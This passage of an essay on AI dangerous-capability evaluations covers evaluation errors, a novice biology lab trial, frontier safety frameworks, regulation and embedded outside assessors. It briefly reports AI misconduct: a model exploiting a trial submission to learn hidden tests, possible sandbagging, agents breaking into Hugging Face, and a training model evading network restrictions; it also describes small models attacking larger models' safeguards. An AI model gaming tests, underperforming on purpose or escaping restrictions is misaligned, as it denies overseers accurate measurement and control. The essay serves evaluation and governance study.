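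Cheating can also be evidence of a different danger. Sol used a trial submission containing an exploit to learn about the hidden tests. METR was right not to count that as software engineering, but it might reasonably have earned some credit on a test of hacking ability.

Leaked answers are a simpler problem. OpenAI first reported that a helpful-only o3 with web access scored 43% on its test of finding errors in published protocols, where the median expert scores 42%. The model's score fell below the expert's after further work to remove results it could have looked up. Web access makes such leaks hard to avoid, but a model tested without it is weaker than the one users will have. Testers can avoid this problem by using unpublished questions.

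The choice of tasks can change a score just as much. For the ChatGPT agent tests, OpenAI replaced its hacking challenges with newer ones and dropped some trivial ones. Models scored roughly 30 to 50% lower on the new set, and OpenAI had to retest o3 and o4-mini for a fair comparison. A cut-off suited to the old set would have been far too high for the new one.

Automatic graders make mistakes too. Riegler and colleagues used small models to attack the safeguards of two larger ones, 225 times each, with requests such as a phishing template. A language model grading the replies judged 40% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 successful, but a person who read those replies found nothing usable in any of them. The grader had often given credit for neatly structured refusals. For GPT-4o, the figures were 61% from the grader and 46% from the reader. Only one person did the reading, but three other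 automatic graders with a stricter scoring guide also found far less harm in Claude's replies than in GPT-4o's. The experiment tested safeguards rather than ability, but a danger test with the same kind of grader could go wrong in the same way.

### What 153 novices did in a laboratory

All these faults concern the score itself. A correct score can also exaggerate the danger if the test is a poor guide to what people can do. By mid-2025, the leading models were beating experts on written tests of laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested in a real laboratory whether this meant the models could turn a novice into a competent virologist.

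Researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly split them into two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

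The result suggests that these models helped beginners less than written tests had indicated. The participants' experience offers some reasons. Both groups found YouTube more useful than any single AI model, presumably because text cannot show how to handle cells the way a video can. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials, and the novices did not notice errors that an expert might have caught. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

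But this trial is itself a negative test, and its sensitivity was low. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because hardly anyone finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If we had thought a doubling 30% likely beforehand, and the trial had a 5% chance of a false alarm, its main result would lower our estimate to about 22%.

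The other results point to a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was larger and significant. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people than in the other group completing each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

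The upper end of that range puts a limit on how much the models helped, which a clearance needs and a benchmark score can't supply. Whether 2.6 times is low enough depends on the threshold. OpenAI's threshold is whether a model can "meaningfully" help a novice, and the Google DeepMind paper notes how much work it takes to turn such a word into a number.

The ceiling also applies only to those novices and those models. Participants had four hours of AI training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, even though a photograph of a failing cell culture is an obvious thing to show a model. More practised users might have gained more. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues advise against using the trial to estimate the worst case, and models have improved considerably since then.

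The trial overlapped with the ChatGPT agent ruling, and for roughly the last two weeks participants could use GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High. Its result is weak evidence that OpenAI was more cautious than necessary about novices in 2025. OpenAI had no such result when it had to decide, and even this one could not have ruled out a sizeable benefit.

### Where the errors lean towards clearance

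The net bias depends mostly on the kind of test. For long computer tasks, such as network attacks and software projects, it is probably towards clearing the model, because these tasks are the most sensitive to token limits, poor memory handling and small mistakes in tool calls, all of which lower the score. This bias is strongest when a developer tests a new kind of model in an old harness, as happened with o1, and when the model's developer has changed the tool format since the testers last built a scaffold.

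How much a low score is likely to understate a model's capability depends on the threshold. Early checkpoints, short tests and weak elicitation make a model look less capable, but a practice network without defenders makes it look more capable than it would be against a guarded company. For a threshold about attacks on well-defended targets, the missing defenders could cancel or outweigh the other effects, and nobody has measured which. For a threshold about attacks on ordinary small businesses, many of which have no one watching, a low score probably still understates the model's capability.

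Written biology questions are more likely to overstate a model's danger than to understate it, at least for thresholds about novices. A question that takes one reply needs little scaffolding, and a helpful-only version of the model removes most of the refusals. The remaining sources of error are leaked answers and the gap between knowing a procedure and carrying it out, both of which make a model look more dangerous than it is. A low score is therefore fairly good evidence that a model is below the threshold, provided that the questions are hard and the model had web access, but a high score is poor evidence that it is above. This reasoning doesn't apply in the same way to thresholds about experts, who can spot the model's mistakes and need less help with the practical work.

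Low scores are hardest to interpret in AI research. Cheating can change the score by a factor of more than 20, the tasks with checkable answers leave out much of what researchers do, and a limited budget affects the longest tasks first. Tests in this area may overstate one model's ability and understate another's, so a developer can't correct the scores by adding a standard number of points.

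## Rules and practices meant to prevent false clearance

Because no fixed correction works for scores that are too low, developers have to avoid the errors during testing. Companies have promised to do this in their frameworks, and California and the EU have given those promises some legal weight. In late 2026, OpenAI began to require evidence of safety during training and to let outside assessors work on its premises. Most of these rules cover how hard testers must try to draw out a model's capabilities. They include less about which version to test and very little about how long tests should run.

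### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 to determine whether a model has reached a threshold. In May 2026, it added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's SB-53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) wrote at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

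| Question | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which version must OpenAI test? | "The deployment candidate model" | The model "before deployment" |
| How hard must testers try? | Highest-capability settings, best available scaffolds, almost no refusals | No methods named, but a one-time test counts as a lower bound |
| How long must testing last? | No minimum | No minimum |
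| When must OpenAI reassess a changed model? | If release conditions change significantly, or an update brings "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" | Under EU law, if something has "materially undermined" its case that the risk is acceptable |
| Must outsiders test the model? | If OpenAI wants deeper testing, and "when available and feasible" | OpenAI "may" ask outside experts |

OpenAI ran its threshold tests for o1 on a near-final checkpoint, so testing the deployment candidate goes further. But OpenAI promises only to "approximate" what an attacker could get out of the candidate, and doesn't define how closely the tested version has to match it. OpenAI could still test a near-final checkpoint and argue that the later changes were small.

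The rule on updates is circular. OpenAI has to reassess a small update if the model has become much more capable than expected, but it can only find that out by testing the update. The lighter tests in the 2026 document could solve this, but OpenAI promises only that it "may from time to time" run them. It's also unclear how big a gain would require reassessment. For example, the rule doesn't make clear whether the o1 update of December 2024 would count, though it fixed eight percentage points more software problems than the version in the system card.

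For models under EU law, OpenAI names further post-training as a possible reason to update its published report on a model. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, unless it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The older model may stay in use after the new release.

OpenAI is most specific about elicitation, but it adjusts the effort to "the level of expected access", giving the example of fine-tuning a model whose weights it is going to release. For closed models, it has therefore not clearly promised the fine-tuning tests that Steven Adler had asked for. OpenAI doesn't address how this could weaken its protection against theft. A High ruling triggers stronger security, so a closed model that looks harmless only because nobody fine-tuned it will get weaker security, and someone who steals it can then fine-tune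 it.

A "not crossed" ruling needs an upper bound on the model's capability, which OpenAI mentions in one place. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI says one possible response is to use "a conservative upper bound" of what the model would score if it were trying. It doesn't suggest this for models that score low because of a bad scaffold, although the effect on the score is the same.

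The 2026 document also treats one-time tests as a lower bound on ability, yet its next paragraph says some evaluations can "help rule out" that a model has reached a threshold. Both can be true, because failure is good evidence if an attack can't succeed without the tested skill and testers have tried hard to bring that skill out. But if the model failed because its tool calls were malformed, the test has ruled out nothing. OpenAI leaves out that condition. It promises "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't give their sizes.

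Under the Preparedness Framework, testing is geared towards speed. OpenAI wrote that more frequent releases require faster, automated tests, with periodic "deeper dives" to validate them. Most of the slow work happens in these deep dives, which start when the Safety Advisory Group requests them. The group has little reason to request one if a broken tool has produced a comfortably low score.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the common elements

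METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation among the elements that company policies share, and describes it as an intention to test "in a way that does not underestimate the full capabilities of the model". This intention is hard to check from outside, because a company can sincerely hold it and still use a poor scaffold. Another common element is a timetable for tests before release, during training and after release.

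A timetable is easier to check if it contains numbers. Anthropic's 2024 policy set limits of six months and a fourfold rise in effective compute, and Google DeepMind measures its early-warning distances in the same units. Anyone with access to a company's records could confirm whether it had kept to such a rule. OpenAI's criterion, "unexpectedly significant", can't be checked this way because it depends on what OpenAI expected.

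But numerical triggers like these miss gains from better scaffolds. Anthropic has since changed its policy to rely mainly on Risk Reports and outside review of them. In its review, METR disputed Anthropic's reasoning about AI research.

### What California and the EU require

California's SB-53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The act lets the company decide which checkpoint to test, how long the tests run and how much effort to put into elicitation.

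Fining companies for breaking their own promises makes vague promises safer for them than precise ones. OpenAI says it "may" ask outside experts to test a model, so it could comply without ever asking one, while a company that promised 20 days of testing and stopped after 15 would be in violation. New York's RAISE Act also grew out of company frameworks, and it will have the same weakness wherever it relies on their wording.

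California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Nothing in the article concerns how OpenAI tests for capability thresholds, so the suit does not appear to be about those tests.

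In the EU, a developer of the most capable general-purpose models can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the code of practice. A developer that signs must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. According to Charnock and colleagues, the code recommends 20 working days for most evaluations. METR had ten working days with Claude Opus 5.5, half the recommended time. A shorter test isn't automatically a breach, because the figure is a recommendation. OpenAI did not include the 20-day figure in the framework it wrote partly to meet the code.

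The EU has stronger means of checking than California's fines. Since August 2026, as Riegler and colleagues explain, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models itself and restrict a model's availability. It could therefore repeat a company's tests with a better scaffold and a larger budget, if it had staff skilled at elicitation.

The rules also leave a gap in who has to test. Riegler and colleagues point out that the AI Act assigns duties to providers, deployers, distributors and importers, and that a person who builds a scaffold around somebody else's model fits none of these roles well. If a small company releases a hacking harness that lifts a cleared model over a threshold, the model's developer will have tested without that harness, and the harness builder has no clear duty to test. Riegler and colleagues would give the duty to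 whoever controls the combined system and can foresee what it will do. That is sensible for a commercial product but would be hard to enforce against an anonymous volunteer who posts code online, so the model's developer would still have to watch for new scaffolds. OpenAI promises to do so and to reassess its evaluations "as needed".

### How the frameworks score

Writing a framework that covers the EU code is fairly easy. METR (2025) has released a public-domain example with sample wording and placeholders for a developer to fill in. Stelling and colleagues (December 2025) tried to measure how much companies had really committed to.

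They scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

A company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 54%. For the part of the study closest to threshold determinations, which covers how companies define acceptable risk and turn it into measurable limits, it would score only 39%:

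| Area | Best practice combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

A company with weak governance can copy a competitor's better practices, but no company in the group sets thresholds well enough to be a model for the others. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good practice in this area may still have to be invented.

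They also found that companies left themselves discretion at the important points, using phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", and that some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear reason. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, which other dangerous industries use as one way to check whether staff follow the rules.

The percentages are partly a matter of judgement, and the standard comes from industries with decades of practice, so 18% doesn't mean that a company does 18% of what it should. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they caution that companies may do more or less than they have written down. The frameworks have also changed since then. Anthropic rewrote the policy that was scored two months later.

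### Safety cases and reviews during training

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was still preparing the next version and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI ruled under the existing framework that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity.

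New practices came before new rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) argued that the company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case like those in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

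Requiring such a document before training continues could reduce the error from early checkpoints, since each new stage would need fresh evidence about the model at that stage. It could also reduce the error from weak elicitation if the author had to state how much more capability a skilled user might draw out than the testers did. OpenAI's early guidelines, however, cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misbehaving models. These help to contain a dangerous model but do less to establish whether tests would have detected the danger.

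In November, OpenAI described a review that a model must pass before each move to wider use. Later reviews add little if they rely on the same faulty scaffold as the first.

These measures take time. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November announcement, says OpenAI expects its safety reviews to slow releases. It also reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around network restrictions and gained limited internet access on 20 September. In *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, OpenAI wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

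Monitoring also takes a lot of computing, about 20% extra for OpenAI's new monitoring, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI may notice an ability in everyday use that its tests failed to bring out, so monitoring can partly remedy a false clearance that has already happened.

On 30 November, OpenAI also proposed that the industry base shared thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. A perplexity test takes little time and involves no scaffold, tool calls or refusals, so it avoids most of the faults that make a model look less capable than it is. But much of what makes a model dangerous comes after it has learned to predict text. Post-training greatly improved GPT-4 on METR's agent tasks, and new tools can improve a model further.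 A threshold based only on perplexity could clear a model that later training had made much better at hacking. OpenAI would require developers to show, before passing the first threshold, that they can still monitor their models, which gives some protection against this.

### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It offered assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code and training data.

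Embedded assessments give outside testers more time than they usually get. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Assessors who can examine several checkpoints over months could in principle reduce all three errors. They could see what late training changed, repair their tools and learn from OpenAI's engineers how to give a model commands, which METR didn't know when it tested o1.

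But the first assessments are about whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce comes closest to addressing false clearance, because it will judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough, but no assessor is assigned to check a ruling that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

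Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but objected that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The checks OpenAI has promised are mostly internal. It will assess its governance framework at least once a year, and employees can report suspected violations of the Preparedness Framework. An employee who knows that a test used the wrong checkpoint can report it, but the public may never find out.

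Researchers outside the company also complained about access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before it talks substantively with anyone not on an approved list. These limits matter for elicitation because the staff who trained a model know which prompts and tools bring out the most capability. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

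The arrangement gives outsiders more than they had before but less than Altman promised. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's project is "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed.

The publication terms are better than the access terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but can't request removals just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo Research can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may disclose the refusal. According to Mowshowitz, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

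An earlier investigation shows that even investigators with good access can quickly run short of time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days at OpenAI, over three visits. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as "significantly worse" than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

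Tests of dangerous capabilities before release still depend on the access each developer chooses to give. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to a final checkpoint, the developer's own harness and a version without refusals. Testing the final checkpoint removes the error that comes from testing an earlier version, and the other two reduce the error from weak elicitation. The main drawback for the developer is security, since a model that refuses nothing is dangerous if it leaks. OpenAI has not promised outside testers this access for every model.
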